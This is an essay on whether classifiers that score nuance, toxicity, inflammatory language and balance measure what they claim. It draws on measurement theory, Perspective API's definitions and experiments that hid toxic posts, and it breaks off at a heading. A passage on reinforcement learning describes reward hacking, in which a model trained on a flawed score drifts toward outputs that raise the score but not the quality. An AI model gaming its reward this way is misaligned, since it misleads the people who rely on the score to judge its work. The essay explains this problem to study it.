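# Do classifiers of nuance, inflammatory language and balance measure what they claim, and what happens when AI is trained on them?

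## What a classifier of nuance or balance claims to measure

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label or a number to a passage of text. Over the past decade developers have built classifiers for qualities much harder to define than spam, such as whether a comment is toxic, whether an argument is nuanced, or whether an answer about taxes or abortion is politically balanced. Some are small models that engineers train on hand-labelled text. Others are AI judges, which are large language models given a prompt that specifies what to score. The best known of these classifiers is probably Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Google's unit Jigsaw.

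Scores of this kind were first used to sort comments. Developers now also use them to choose the text a language model learns from and to reward some of its outputs over others. The scores therefore affect how the model writes for everyone who uses it, so a "nuance" score should measure nuance rather than something that often accompanies it. Psychologists and political scientists have studied this kind of problem since the 1950s under the name of measurement theory, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

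### A score that counts "however"

A hypothetical balance score counts how often "however", "although" and "on the other hand" appear in a text and divides by the text's length. It gives the same essay the same score every time. But an essay that attacks one party's tax plan from start to finish scores high if it uses "however" to move from each defect to the next, while an essay that sets out each party's case in its own section without using any of those terms scores zero.

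The counter has perfect reliability, meaning that it gives the same result across repeats, raters or versions. It has almost no construct validity, which is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading the score as a measure of the quality it is named after. (Almost none, rather than none: texts that weigh two sides probably do use "however" a bit more often, which is how somebody might come to build such a thing.)

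Psychologists faced the same problem long before language models. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) discusses whether a patient who counts the dots in a test drawing shows "compulsive rigidity". The obvious check is to compare the dot-counting with psychiatrists' ratings. But a psychiatrist might rate an easy-going patient as rigid partly because he leaned over to straighten a desk blotter, which is not clearly better evidence of rigidity than counting dots. Similarly, human labels are the usual standard for judging a nuance classifier, but they are also fallible evidence of nuance.

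A little algebra helps to keep the two kinds of failure apart. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, start from the simple case of measuring a person's height with a ruler. Each reading is the true height plus an error:

reading = h + ε

If the errors ε are random and average zero, the mean of many readings approaches h. If the ruler is missing its first inch, each reading becomes h + b + ε, where b is one inch, and repeating the measurement does not remove b. Reliability concerns ε, and validity mainly concerns b. The "however" counter has an ε of exactly zero, so all of its error is in b. Because b changes from text to text, subtracting a constant cannot correct it.

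Real scores can be unreliable too. Jacobs and Wallach describe how a statistical model of "teacher effectiveness" gave Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience, 6 points out of 100 one year and 96 the next. According to *Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001), some methodologists accept a score this noisy as valid if it is right on average, while others treat reliability as a precondition. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) points out that when only reliability is at fault, researchers may be able to keep at least part of their theory of the quality and build better proxies for it. When validity is poor, they can't count on keeping any of the theory, because the definition itself may be wrong.

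### From an everyday word to a number

The political scientists Adcock and Collier, with concepts like democracy in mind, divide measurement into four levels. The first is the background concept, everything that people mean by a word such as "balance". The second is the construct, an explicit definition that researchers narrow from the background concept. The third is the operationalisation, the procedure that turns the construct into numbers: the instructions to raters, the labels they give, the classifier trained on those labels, and the threshold that separates high from low. The fourth level consists of the scores of particular texts.

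*Position* (2025), by Wallach, Desai and colleagues, adapts this scheme to generative AI and works through an example. Suppose a company wants to know how much of a chatbot's output demeans social groups. It first has to say which groups, perhaps women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. Next it looks for patterns in language that make a text demeaning, such as comparing a group to animals, objects or a disease. It then defines a count for each pattern and a rule for combining the counts, in this case addition. The company settles all these definitions before it decides who will do the counting (sociolinguists, members of the groups, crowdworkers), writes guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and runs a pilot.

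The order matters because it shows whether a fault lies in the construct or in the operationalisation. A colleague might notice that the list of patterns leaves out slurs, and members of the groups might object that it also leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational". Those are faults in the construct, and retraining the classifier will not fix them. A bug that drops one of the counts from the sum is a fault in the operationalisation, which an engineer can fix without consulting anyone. Wallach and colleagues say a main reason for writing the definition down separately is that laypeople can then argue about it, which they can hardly do with a set of model weights.

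Machine learning researchers often skip this step. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models, give a general definition of a stereotype and leave the rest to crowdworkers. As Wallach and colleagues note, each worker then has to decide whether, say, a factually true generalisation about a group counts. The workers end up using slightly different definitions, which nobody records. The builder of the "however" counter also skipped the step, and never chose whether balance means equal space for each side, space in proportion to the evidence, or the same treatment of matched requests from left and right. Without that choice, there is no definition against which the counter could be shown to be wrong.

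### Evidence that a score deserves its name

Adcock and Collier found 37 different adjectives attached to the word "validity". Like most later writers, they treat these as different kinds of evidence for the same claim, that a score means what its users take it to mean. Jacobs and Wallach sort the evidence into seven aspects, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies their scheme to AI judges. The most useful aspects for text scores are content, convergent, discriminant, predictive and consequential validity.

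A measure has content validity when it covers all the relevant parts of the construct and nothing else. According to Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, a measure can be too narrow and leave out parts of the construct, or too broad and pick up unrelated things. Most measures do some of both. The "however" counter misses any balance expressed without connectives, and it also picks up a formal prose style.

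Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same construct, and it is good evidence only if those measures are themselves good. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending. COMPAS uses arrests as a proxy for crimes, so it would probably agree quite well with other tools that do the same, and the agreement would hide their shared error. Two nuance classifiers trained on the same labels have the same problem. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) describes reliability as agreement between two very similar methods and validity as agreement between two very different ones, with a continuum in between.

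They also argued for discriminant validity, the ability of a measure to stay distinct from measures of other constructs. Their method is to measure several traits in several ways and compare all the correlations. One of their tables uses data from 1934 on schoolchildren whose courtesy, honesty, poise and drive researchers had measured through both classmates' ratings and a word-association test. Classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74. The word test's courtesy scores correlated at 0.13 with classmates' ratings of courtesy and at 0.14 with their ratings of honesty. The correlations mostly reflected the method used to measure the traits. Classmates probably liked some children more than others and rated them higher on every trait, which psychologists call a halo effect.

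If the same raters mark a comment for nuance, respect and reasoning in one sitting, all three labels may record how much they liked the comment, and three classifiers trained on those labels will then learn the same thing. A "nuance" score may also be measuring length if it rises and falls with word count.

A score has predictive validity if it predicts something outside itself that should be related to the construct. A score for inflammatory language, for example, might predict which threads moderators later have to close. Such predictions are useful evidence, but they do little to show what the score measures. Cronbach and Meehl remark that an employer does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, as long as the block test predicts something the employer does care about.

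Consequential validity concerns what happens when people use the score. Jacobs and Wallach describe how school districts used scores of teacher effectiveness to decide who kept their jobs, and how teachers then taught to the test. Messick, who brought consequences into the study of validity, did not want them treated as a separate type of validity, and he distinguished harm caused by bad measurement from harm caused by the policy that uses the score. If a toxicity filter removes harmless posts because the classifier gives high scores to a dialect, the harm comes from bad measurement. The policy is responsible if the filter correctly removes real abuse but this leaves a model worse at recognising abuse.

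Messick also insisted that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test itself, so it has to be checked again for each new group and setting. A score has measurement invariance if it means the same thing for different groups, languages or settings. A physics exam written in dense prose lacks it, because students who know physics but read poorly get low marks. A nuance score that goes up with the number of subordinate clauses would similarly underrate people writing in a second language. When invariance fails, two groups' average scores may differ because the groups differ in the quality being measured or because the measure works differently for each group, and the averages alone are not enough to determine which.

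### Words that describe and judge at once

Nuance, inflammatory language and balance present a further difficulty that length and topic do not, because the terms both describe and evaluate. Someone who calls an answer nuanced is saying that it draws distinctions and admits exceptions, but is also praising it. Similarly, someone who calls an answer inflammatory is both describing and condemning it. Following Bernard Williams, philosophers call such concepts "thick", in contrast to "thin" concepts like "good" and "right", which carry little description.

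*We should not align quantitative measures with stakeholder values* calls a choice value-laden only if the evidence leaves it open and it has morally significant consequences. Choosing between Fahrenheit and Celsius doesn't meet the second condition, and neither does choosing whether to measure a text's length in words or characters. Deciding whether a flat condemnation of slavery should lose points for nuance meets both.

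In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, the philosopher Anna Alexandrova defines a mixed claim as an empirical claim about a cause or a correlation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic judgement. Her examples come from research on well-being, such as the finding that long commutes go with lower well-being. Psychologists measure well-being as a surplus of pleasant over unpleasant feelings, as satisfaction with one's life, or as flourishing, and choosing one of these measures requires a judgement about what a good life is. "Training on filtered data made the model's answers more balanced" is also a mixed claim. Alexandrova distinguishes mixed claims from the more familiar ways in which values enter science, such as deciding what is worth studying or how much proof to demand before banning a drug, which don't make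 a value judgement part of the finding itself.

Two people can agree on what a comment means and whom it attacks, and still disagree about whether it is inflammatory, because one of them thinks the anger is deserved. One could conclude that the labels record the raters' attitudes rather than a property of the text. A classifier trained on those labels would then predict attitudes, and it would be a mistake to call its output a measurement of the text.

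The objection is right about unstated standards but weaker against stated ones. Alexandrova discusses Ernest Nagel's distinction between appraising, which means endorsing an ideal and judging things by it, and estimating, which means judging how far something shows the features that the ideal lists. A doctor can estimate how anaemic a patient is without any view on whether anaemia is bad. In the same way, a rater can report whether a text states each side's main argument in terms that side would accept, without thinking that texts should. Even someone who doubts that there are facts about "balance" can accept that there is a fact, or nearly one, about whether a text does this.

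Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, show what this looks like for hate speech, a highly contested concept. They defined an eight-level scale that runs from support for the systematic killing of a group, through neutral speech, to supportive speech about a group. They took their list of protected groups from American hate-crime law. They split the construct into components, had about 10,000 crowdworkers in the United States rate 50,000 comments on those components, and combined the ratings into one continuous score. Readers can therefore tell what the score refers to and whose ratings it came from, and anyone who rejects the definition can say where it goes wrong.

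The reply has a limit, because showing that a measure is valid relative to a standard does not show that the standard is the right one. The dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, is an example. Critics called it unfair because it wrongly scored Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Its maker, Northpointe, answered that a high score meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Later work showed that no tool can meet both standards of fairness when the two groups reoffend at different rates. Jacobs and Wallach argue that the two sides held different ideas of what fairness is, although they seemed to be disagreeing about mathematics.

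Scholars disagree about who should write the standard. Alexandrova asks researchers to make the value judgements in their measures explicit, to check whether the result holds under a different standard, and to consult the people concerned. Alexandrova and Fabian tried the last of these by developing a definition of thriving with Turn2us, a British anti-poverty charity. Others reject fitting measures to stakeholders' values at all. Whoever writes the standard, a bare "balance: 0.8" on a dashboard is a broader claim than its makers could support. They could make it testable by stating the definition and scope, as in "balance as defined in this document, for questions about American politics asked in English: 0.8".

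### Agreement beyond luck

A first test of a stated standard is whether two people who apply it to the same text reach the same answer. The share of cases on which they agree is a poor guide, because raters who hardly ever use a label will agree most of the time by luck. Statisticians therefore use chance-corrected agreement. The most common version for two raters is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

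Here p_o is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each rater assigned labels at random, using each label as often as that rater actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

Suppose Ann and Ben each mark 100 comments as nuanced or not:

| | Ben: nuanced | Ben: not nuanced | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
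| Ann: nuanced | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Ann: not nuanced | 10 | 75 | 85 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 85 of the 100 comments, so p_o is 0.85. By chance, they would both say "nuanced" in 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 of cases and both say "not nuanced" in 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, so p_e is 0.71. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71), or about 0.48, which means they achieved roughly half of the possible agreement above chance. Of the 25 comments that at least one of them called nuanced, they agreed on only 10. Two raters who each marked a random 5% of comments as nuanced would agree about 90% of the time, with an expected kappa of 0. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement, and it can handle more than two raters, missing ratings and graded scales.

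Raters sometimes disagree because one is stricter and sees hatred at a lower level than another, even though both put the comments in much the same order. Kennedy and colleagues estimate each rater's strictness with a statistical model and remove it from the score, which they argue makes the usual agreement statistics unnecessary as a check on quality. That seems fair if raters differ only in strictness, but if they have different ideas of what hatred is, there is no single order to recover.

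High agreement between raters does not show that they are measuring the right thing, since two copies of the "however" counter would agree perfectly. Pita (2026), in *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?*, makes this argument about language models that label text for social scientists. These models often match trained human coders, and researchers tend to take the match as proof of validity, but a model can reach the same label by relying on a surface feature that happens to correlate with the construct. Humans can rely on the same feature. Pita cites a study in which ChatGPT and human raters scored transcripts of speed dates for romantic attraction, and the researchers knew which couples had later exchanged contact details. The scores of model and humans correlated with one another at between 0.21 and 0.35, but with what the couples actually did at only about 0.12. Both had taken negative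 wording as a sign of rejection, when in these transcripts it had a weak positive correlation with attraction. This is a single study, and the outcome is hard to predict, but a chance-corrected agreement figure would have counted that shared mistake in the raters' favour.

### Three routes from score to training

A score becomes a training signal once it helps decide what a model learns from. The simplest method is filtering, in which developers run the classifier over a large collection of text, set a threshold, and drop the documents on the wrong side of it before training starts. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, surveyed 241 papers that use or study the Perspective toxicity classifier and found 29 that used it to filter training data. Filtering changes the mix of documents the model learns from. It acts on each document once and cannot change how anyone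 writes, since the documents already exist. If the classifier gives high toxicity scores to angry but accurate testimony, the model will see less such testimony, and nothing in the finished model will show what is missing.

Another method is to choose the best of several outputs. The model writes, say, sixteen answers to one prompt, the classifier or AI judge scores them, and the developer keeps the top one to show to the user or to use as an example in further training. This method can only select answers the model could already write, and it favours those that were scored too high. If each score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves of the same width, then on average half of the winner's lead over a typical candidate is real and half is error. Adding candidates increases the lead but doesn't change the proportion that is error.

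Reinforcement learning goes furthest. The model writes answers, each answer gets a score as its reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. Then the cycle repeats, many thousands of times. The reward often comes from a reward model, a separate network that developers train on human preferences between pairs of answers, but a toxicity classifier or an AI judge with a rubric (written marking criteria) can fill the same place. A common form of the objective is to maximise

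average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance is a statistical measure of how far the model's output has drifted and β sets how much drift costs. Random error in the reward does limited damage here, because over many updates it tends to cancel, as it does over many readings of a ruler. The systematic part, the b of the sawn-off ruler, pushes the same way every time. Under the "however" counter the updates would favour answers with more and more connectives, including answers of a sort that the starting model almost never wrote, until the drift penalty outweighed the gain. When the reward goes up in this way and the quality behind it does not, researchers speak of reward hacking.

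## How nuance and inflammatory language are defined

Jigsaw has written a one-sentence definition of each quality that Perspective API scores, so anyone can compare the scores with the definitions. The main score is toxicity. In 2024 Jigsaw announced experimental "bridging attributes" for qualities that help people talk across a divide, including nuance, reasoning, curiosity, compassion and respect. *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reprints all of these definitions. The definitions of alienation and moral outrage come from *Annotator in the Loop* (Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues, 2024), a study in which Jigsaw staff and outside researchers had a small group of raters label news comments.

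| Quality | Definition, paraphrased | What a rater has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and likely to make people leave a discussion | Manner of the text; readers' reaction |
| Nuance | Brings in several points of view, in an attempt to give a full picture or add useful detail | Content of the text; author's aim |
| Reasoning | Makes specific or well-reasoned points that add to understanding, without disrespect or provocation | Content and manner of the text |
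| Curiosity | Tries to clarify or asks follow-up questions, to understand a person or idea better | Content of the text; author's aim |
| Compassion | Identifies with other people's feelings, or shows concern or support for them | Attitude the author expresses |
| Respect | Shows deference or appreciation, or acknowledges the validity of another person | Attitude the author expresses |
| Alienation | Refers to opponents as less human, inferior or outside a group's norms | Content of the text |
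| Moral outrage | Directs anger, disgust or frustration at people who violate ethical standards | Emotion the author expresses, and its target |

Alienation comes closest to a plain description of a text, because a rater can underline the words that call a group inferior. Curiosity depends on the author's purpose as well as the words. Someone who writes "Can you even read?" is asking a question but not trying to understand anybody better. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues told their raters to take the author's perspective and consider what he or she felt and intended, and accepted that raters would sometimes guess wrong. Toxicity is the only one of the eight whose definition explicitly depends on what readers will do next.

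Perspective also has an experimental score called "inflammatory", which Jigsaw's documentation defines as "intending to provoke or inflame". This definition concerns the author's intent, although the everyday word suggests an effect on readers. Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, trace the score's labels to tags that New York Times moderators attached to comments they rejected. Bassey Etim, a former community editor at the newspaper, told them that most rejections were tagged "inflammatory", and that the newspaper would probably have used finer tags had it known that a classifier would learn from them. The score therefore reflects what one newspaper's moderators rejected under a very broad tag.

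Some of the definitions overlap, which makes it harder for the scores to measure distinct things (discriminant validity). A closely argued insult cannot count as reasoning, because the definition of reasoning excludes disrespect. Reasoning and toxicity scores should therefore be negatively correlated even if rude people argue as well as polite ones. Kyrychenko and colleagues ran Perspective on chatbot answers from 7,960 conversations and found such a strong positive correlation between nuance and reasoning scores that they merged the two into one variable. Nuanced chatbot answers may really be well reasoned, but a developer who rewards "nuance" in such answers would have trouble showing that it is not just rewarding "reasoning".

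Small differences in wording also matter. Perspective defines respect as an attitude to people, while *Annotator in the Loop* defines it as regard for views that differ from the author's own. "You're a decent man and your argument is rubbish" counts as respectful only under Perspective's definition. The sentence defining nuance is ambiguous. Read strictly, it always requires several points of view, but a hurried rater could easily think useful detail is enough and count a long, one-sided essay with plenty of statistics as nuanced.

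### Toxicity: "and" or "or"

In Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion. According to Rieder and Skop, the instructions for the raters whose labels trained the model instead described a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". Hartmann and colleagues point out that this changes "and" to "or", so a rater could apply the label when a comment met only one of the conditions.

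The public definition of toxicity requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, while the raters' instructions require only one of the two. For example, somebody might write "That was never a penalty, you muppet" under a football report, which is rude but unlikely to make football fans leave. Under an article about farm safety, a surgeon might describe an amputation calmly and in detail, which is polite but will make some readers close the page. Both comments are toxic by the raters' instructions, and neither is toxic by the public definition. A user who reads a high score as "rude and likely to drive people away" is assuming that both conditions hold, but the labels establish only that at least one does.

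Later definitions differ on whether a comment must meet both conditions or only one. Google's launch announcement, *When computers learn to swear*, used "or", and the rating form in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), a study of how raters' identities affect their labels, used "or otherwise". But the label descriptions for one of Jigsaw's public machine-learning competitions required both conditions, as do the prompts in *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), which studies language models as toxicity labellers. One of those prompts also tells the model that addressing someone as "you" is not toxic in itself. Labels from these sources are all called toxicity, although the raters and models applied different rules.

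The versions also differ about whether "you", "a user", "someone" or "people" would leave. A rater who is hard to offend can answer no for herself and yes for people in general. *Critical Perspectives* (2023), which built a benchmark to expose Perspective's errors, could apply the definition consistently only after adding three assumptions. It assumed that it is enough if even a minority of readers would leave, that the surrounding context makes the comment worse, and that the commenter meant harm. Each assumption makes more comments count as toxic, and none is in Jigsaw's definition.

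### Do toxic comments make people leave?

The idea that toxicity drives people away came from its targets. Rieder and Skop report that the project grew out of a meeting between Jigsaw's Conversation AI group and women whom Gamergate, a harassment campaign in the video game world, had tried to silence. Jigsaw also cited a Pew survey in which 27% of American internet users said they had decided not to post something after seeing someone else harassed.

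Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, tested the effects of hiding toxic posts. In July 2022 they recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter advertisements, to install a browser extension that could record and alter what they saw on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. The extension only recorded for the first two weeks. For the next six weeks it hid every post, comment or reply with a toxicity score above 0.3 from 391 randomly chosen participants, and nothing from the other 351. Detoxify, an open-source classifier trained on Jigsaw's data, produced the scores. A score of 0.3 roughly means that three raters in ten would call the text toxic. Hidden posts left no visible gaps, and the recruitment materials did not mention toxicity.

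The extension hid about 7% of what the platforms served, which cut the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%. They then spent less time on the platforms:

| Outcome | Change when toxic posts were hidden |
|---|---|
| Time on Facebook | 1.3 minutes a day less (9.2%) |
| Time on YouTube | 0.6 minutes a day less (6.8%) |
| Time on Twitter | No significant change |
| Posts and comments that Facebook served, counting hidden ones | 23% fewer |
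| Time on 38 similar sites without hiding | 1.8 minutes a day more (22%) |

The Facebook figure for posts and comments includes the hidden ones, so people did scroll less. An index combining all the engagement measures fell by 0.054 standard deviations, a small effect. But a fall is hard to reconcile with the definition. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues remark that the classifier learned from raters who were looking for comments that make people leave, so hiding those comments should, if anything, have kept people around.

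In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, the same researchers found that those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments. A single toxicity score covers both hateful and profane posts, but participants reacted to them differently. They found a hateful post less entertaining than a similar neutral one, and there were signs that they wanted more money to read others like it. They found a profane post more entertaining than its neutral counterpart and did not ask for significantly more money to read similar ones.

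These results are evidence against "likely to make people leave" as a claim about readers in general, but much weaker evidence about the person under attack. The participants were heavy desktop users, averaging nearly an hour a day on the three platforms, and anyone whom harassment had already driven off those platforms could not have joined the study. Time spent is also a poor measure of participation, since someone may read an ugly thread to the end and, like the people in the Pew survey, decide to say nothing. Hartmann and colleagues seem right to conclude that the same toxic comment can repel some readers and engage others, and that Jigsaw's definition treats an effect that depends on the reader as a property of the text alone.

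Engagement also doesn't show whether hiding the posts was good for people. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, ran a similar six-week experiment with 664 users of Facebook, X and Reddit. Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations among users for whom the extension hid toxic posts, and loneliness rose by 0.34. Hiding a similar number of random posts had no such effect. The researchers suspect that people lost sight of what their friends and political allies were arguing about. By contrast, Northwestern University (2026) reports an experiment in which demoting toxic posts and very prolific posters reduced exposure to toxicity without making the platform less enjoyable. Leaving, time spent, enjoyment and mental health are different outcomes, so a definition based on readers' reactions has to specify which one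 it means.

### Older measures of complexity and deliberation

Psychologists and political scientists were scoring similar qualities by hand decades before Perspective, with longer definitions. The closest relative of nuance is integrative complexity, which Peter Suedfeld, Philip Tetlock and other psychologists have used since the 1970s to score speeches, letters and diplomatic messages. It has two components. Differentiation means recognising more than one legitimate perspective on an issue, or more than one dimension of it. Integration means connecting them, for example by describing a trade-off or explaining how one consideration affects another. Trained coders give each passage a score from 1 to 7:

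| Score | What the passage shows | Invented example, on charging drivers to enter a city |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One perspective, no differentiation | "It's a tax on work, full stop." |
| 3 | Differentiation without integration | "It would clean the air. It would also hurt people on night shifts." |
| 5 | Differentiation and some integration | "How much it hurts night workers depends on the buses, so the city has to plan both together." |
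| 7 | A general principle that organises several such connections | An account of how cities should share the costs of clean air, with the charge, the buses and the night workers each in their place |

Scores of 2, 4 and 6 are for passages that fall between the odd-numbered levels. Jigsaw's nuance definition covers differentiation fairly well but barely covers integration, so a list of unconnected viewpoints could get full marks for nuance but only a 3 for integrative complexity. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues cite integrative complexity as a source for their definition of reasoning, even though that definition does not mention multiple perspectives.

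Coders are supposed to score the structure of a passage, regardless of whether its view is true or decent. In *The Slavery Debate in Antebellum America*, Tetlock, Armor and Peterson (1994) scored American politicians' statements on slavery before the Civil War. Abolitionists and slavery's most militant defenders both scored lower for complexity than the politicians in between, who wanted to limit slavery's spread or find a compromise. A researcher can report this without thinking that the compromisers were right, but a developer who uses the same score as a reward favors their style of argument, if not necessarily their position on slavery.

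The standard instrument for measuring deliberation is the Discourse Quality Index, which Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues (2003) introduced in *Measuring Political Deliberation* for coding parliamentary debates. It is based on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's account of what a fair argument requires. Coders pick out the parts of a speech that contain a demand, meaning a proposal about what should or should not happen, and rate each part on several scales. The justification scale runs from 0, for a demand with no reason, to 3, for at least two complete reasons. Other scales record whether the speaker appeals to the common good or to one group's interest, whether anyone interrupted the speaker, and whether the speaker offers a compromise. Three more rate the speaker's respect for the groups that a policy would help, for other people's demands, and for counterarguments. Because the scales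 are separate, a speaker can dismiss an opponent's argument and still score well on justification, which is difficult under Jigsaw's definition of reasoning.

Other researchers separate incivility from intolerance. In *Beyond Incivility* (2022), the communication scholar Patrícia Rossini defines incivility as a matter of tone, such as swearing, mockery and insults, and intolerance as attacks on the rights or equal standing of people and groups. When she coded political comments on Brazilian news sites and Facebook pages, incivility often accompanied opinions backed by reasons, while intolerance was more likely when people who already agreed with each other discussed minorities. A comment can also be civil and intolerant, such as "These families are perfectly pleasant, but their sort should not have the vote." A toxicity classifier that relied on rude words would miss that comment but flag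 a football fan for writing "muppet".

### One comment under a dozen definitions

Consider an invented comment under a local news story:

> The council knew in 2019 that our pipes were lead, and let our kids drink from them for three more years. I get that new pipes would have taken money from the schools. But filters cost twenty pounds. Shame on every one of them.

| Definition | Plausible verdict |
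|---|---|
| Toxicity, public wording | No. It is disrespectful, but other residents are unlikely to leave over it |
| Toxicity, raters' instructions | Yes, for the disrespect alone |
| Inflammatory | Unclear. The author may want to provoke, or may just be angry |
| Nuance | Yes. It gives the council's side as well as detail |
| Reasoning | No. The points are specific, but the last sentence is disrespectful |
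| Curiosity | No |
| Compassion | Unclear. It shows concern for the children's health more than for anyone's feelings |
| Respect, Perspective wording | No |
| Respect, *Annotator in the Loop* wording | Partly. It acknowledges the case for saving money |
| Alienation | No |
| Moral outrage | Yes |
| Integrative complexity | About 3. It recognises two considerations and hardly connects them |
| Discourse Quality Index | Fair on justification and counterarguments, if a coder accepts that it contains a demand |
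| Incivility and intolerance | Mildly uncivil, not intolerant |

Other readers will disagree with some of these verdicts, but anyone who accepts them all must call the comment both toxic and not toxic, and both nuanced and poorly reasoned. Filtering a corpus for high nuance would keep the comment, while filtering for high reasoning or low toxicity might well remove it, even though all three filters sound like ways to select good discussion.

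### The objection to calm as a standard

Chronis (2026) argues that "toxicity" encodes an ideal of calm, referential speech, meaning speech that conveys information about the world. In the comment about the pipes, "Shame on every one of them" adds no information about lead or filters. It publicly blames the councillors, which is probably why the resident wrote the comment. If the councillors deserve the blame, a standard that counts the sentence as a defect favours people who have less to be angry about.

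The objection is strongest against Jigsaw's definition of reasoning, under which a comment that gives a date, a price and a trade-off loses the label because of its tone. It doesn't apply to the definition of compassion, which favors emotional speech. The definition of toxicity refers to disrespect, which is not the same as anger, so a furious but courteous comment does not meet it, though a particular classifier may still label the comment toxic.

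There is also a good case for measuring civility. A newspaper with thousands of comments a day cannot decide which of its angry readers are right, but its moderators can apply a rule about manner to all of them. Rudeness also seems to spread. In the 2022 browser experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that people who saw fewer toxic posts wrote posts that were 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter, although the extension did not alter what they wrote. These are reasons to measure manner and call the result civility, but they don't justify using the same number to measure how good an argument is or how much harm a comment does.

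### Looking for arguments that stay civil

A filter for low toxicity also tends to favour posts on uncontroversial subjects, such as car loans, because people are rarely rude about them. In *Identifying Constructive Conflict in Online Discussions through Controversial yet Toxicity Resilient Posts*, Seckin, Truong and colleagues (2025) look instead for posts on divisive subjects that do not draw toxic replies. They trained one model to predict controversiality, using Wikipedia topics that raters had labelled by whether people would argue about them. They trained another on 1.4 million Reddit posts to predict "toxicity attraction", the average toxicity of the comments directly under a post.

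A post's own toxicity poorly predicted the toxicity of its replies. About 8% of the posts were toxic, but 53% drew at least one toxic comment, and the correlation between a post's toxicity and its toxicity attraction was 0.26. Controversiality had a stronger correlation with toxicity attraction, at 0.48. Some controversial subjects, such as student loan forgiveness and marijuana, still drew fairly civil replies, though abortion and the January 6 riot generally did not. Among controversial posts, those with more questions attracted less toxicity (a correlation of −0.44), as did those with more hedges like "perhaps" (−0.16).

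Seckin and colleagues measured "name-calling" as the share of proper nouns in a post and found that it correlated with toxicity at 0.36. By this measure, a post that mentions Kamala Harris by name scores higher than one that calls all her voters idiots. The correlation may only mean that posts about named politicians attract abuse.

The approach does not penalise disagreement, and it replaces a guess about readers' reactions with a prediction trained on real replies. But it can penalise authors for what other people write. The post "Hating someone for being gay is a lifestyle choice" scored at the 99th percentile for toxicity attraction. A post asking whether people couldn't just move somewhere cooler if global warming becomes a problem scored at the 6th percentile for toxicity attraction and the 81st for controversiality, so by this measure it is a strong example of constructive conflict.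 A platform that ranked posts this way would promote the climate question and demote the defence of gay people because of the replies such posts tend to get.

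## How human raters label these qualities and how far they agree

A classifier for reasoning or respect is trained on the judgments of people who read comments and decide which definitions fit. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues describe this labeling in detail for six qualities. They started with more than 20 candidates and ran two pilots on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. In each pilot, 40 crowdworkers rated a little over 200 posts, with about five ratings per post. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance and 1 when raters agree perfectly, ranged from 0.09 to 0.25 across the qualities in the first pilot. After the researchers rewrote the definitions, it ranged from 0.12 to 0.43 in the second.

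For the main study, the researchers hired eight raters in the United States through a staffing agency and split them into two groups of four. At the interview, candidates labelled examples while explaining their reasoning aloud. Each group then had three 90-minute training sessions, in which the raters labelled comments separately, compared answers and helped to revise the definitions. The researchers did not change the definitions after training. The raters worked about 17 hours a week for ten weeks and had to label at least 30 comments an hour, which left at most two minutes on average to judge each comment on all six qualities. Every week a researcher met each group online to review its agreement figures and discuss difficult comments.

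The groups labelled 11,973 comments that readers had posted on news sites between 2015 and 2017. Few comments show these qualities, so the researchers first scored the collection with a proprietary model and used the scores to select more of the comments likely to show them. They compared the results with an older set of crowd labels:

| Quality | Alpha, crowd raters | Alpha, trained groups |
|---|---|---|
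| Constructive (reasoning) | 0.314 | 0.435 |
| Curiosity | 0.193 | 0.625 |
| Empathy (compassion) | 0.217 | 0.442 |
| Alienation | 0.309 | 0.544 |
| Moral outrage | 0.300 | 0.532 |
| Respect | No data | 0.489 |

The average gain was 0.25, or 0.20 without curiosity. Even so, none of the six reaches 0.667, the minimum that Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the statistic, set for drawing even tentative conclusions.

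### Why agreement rose

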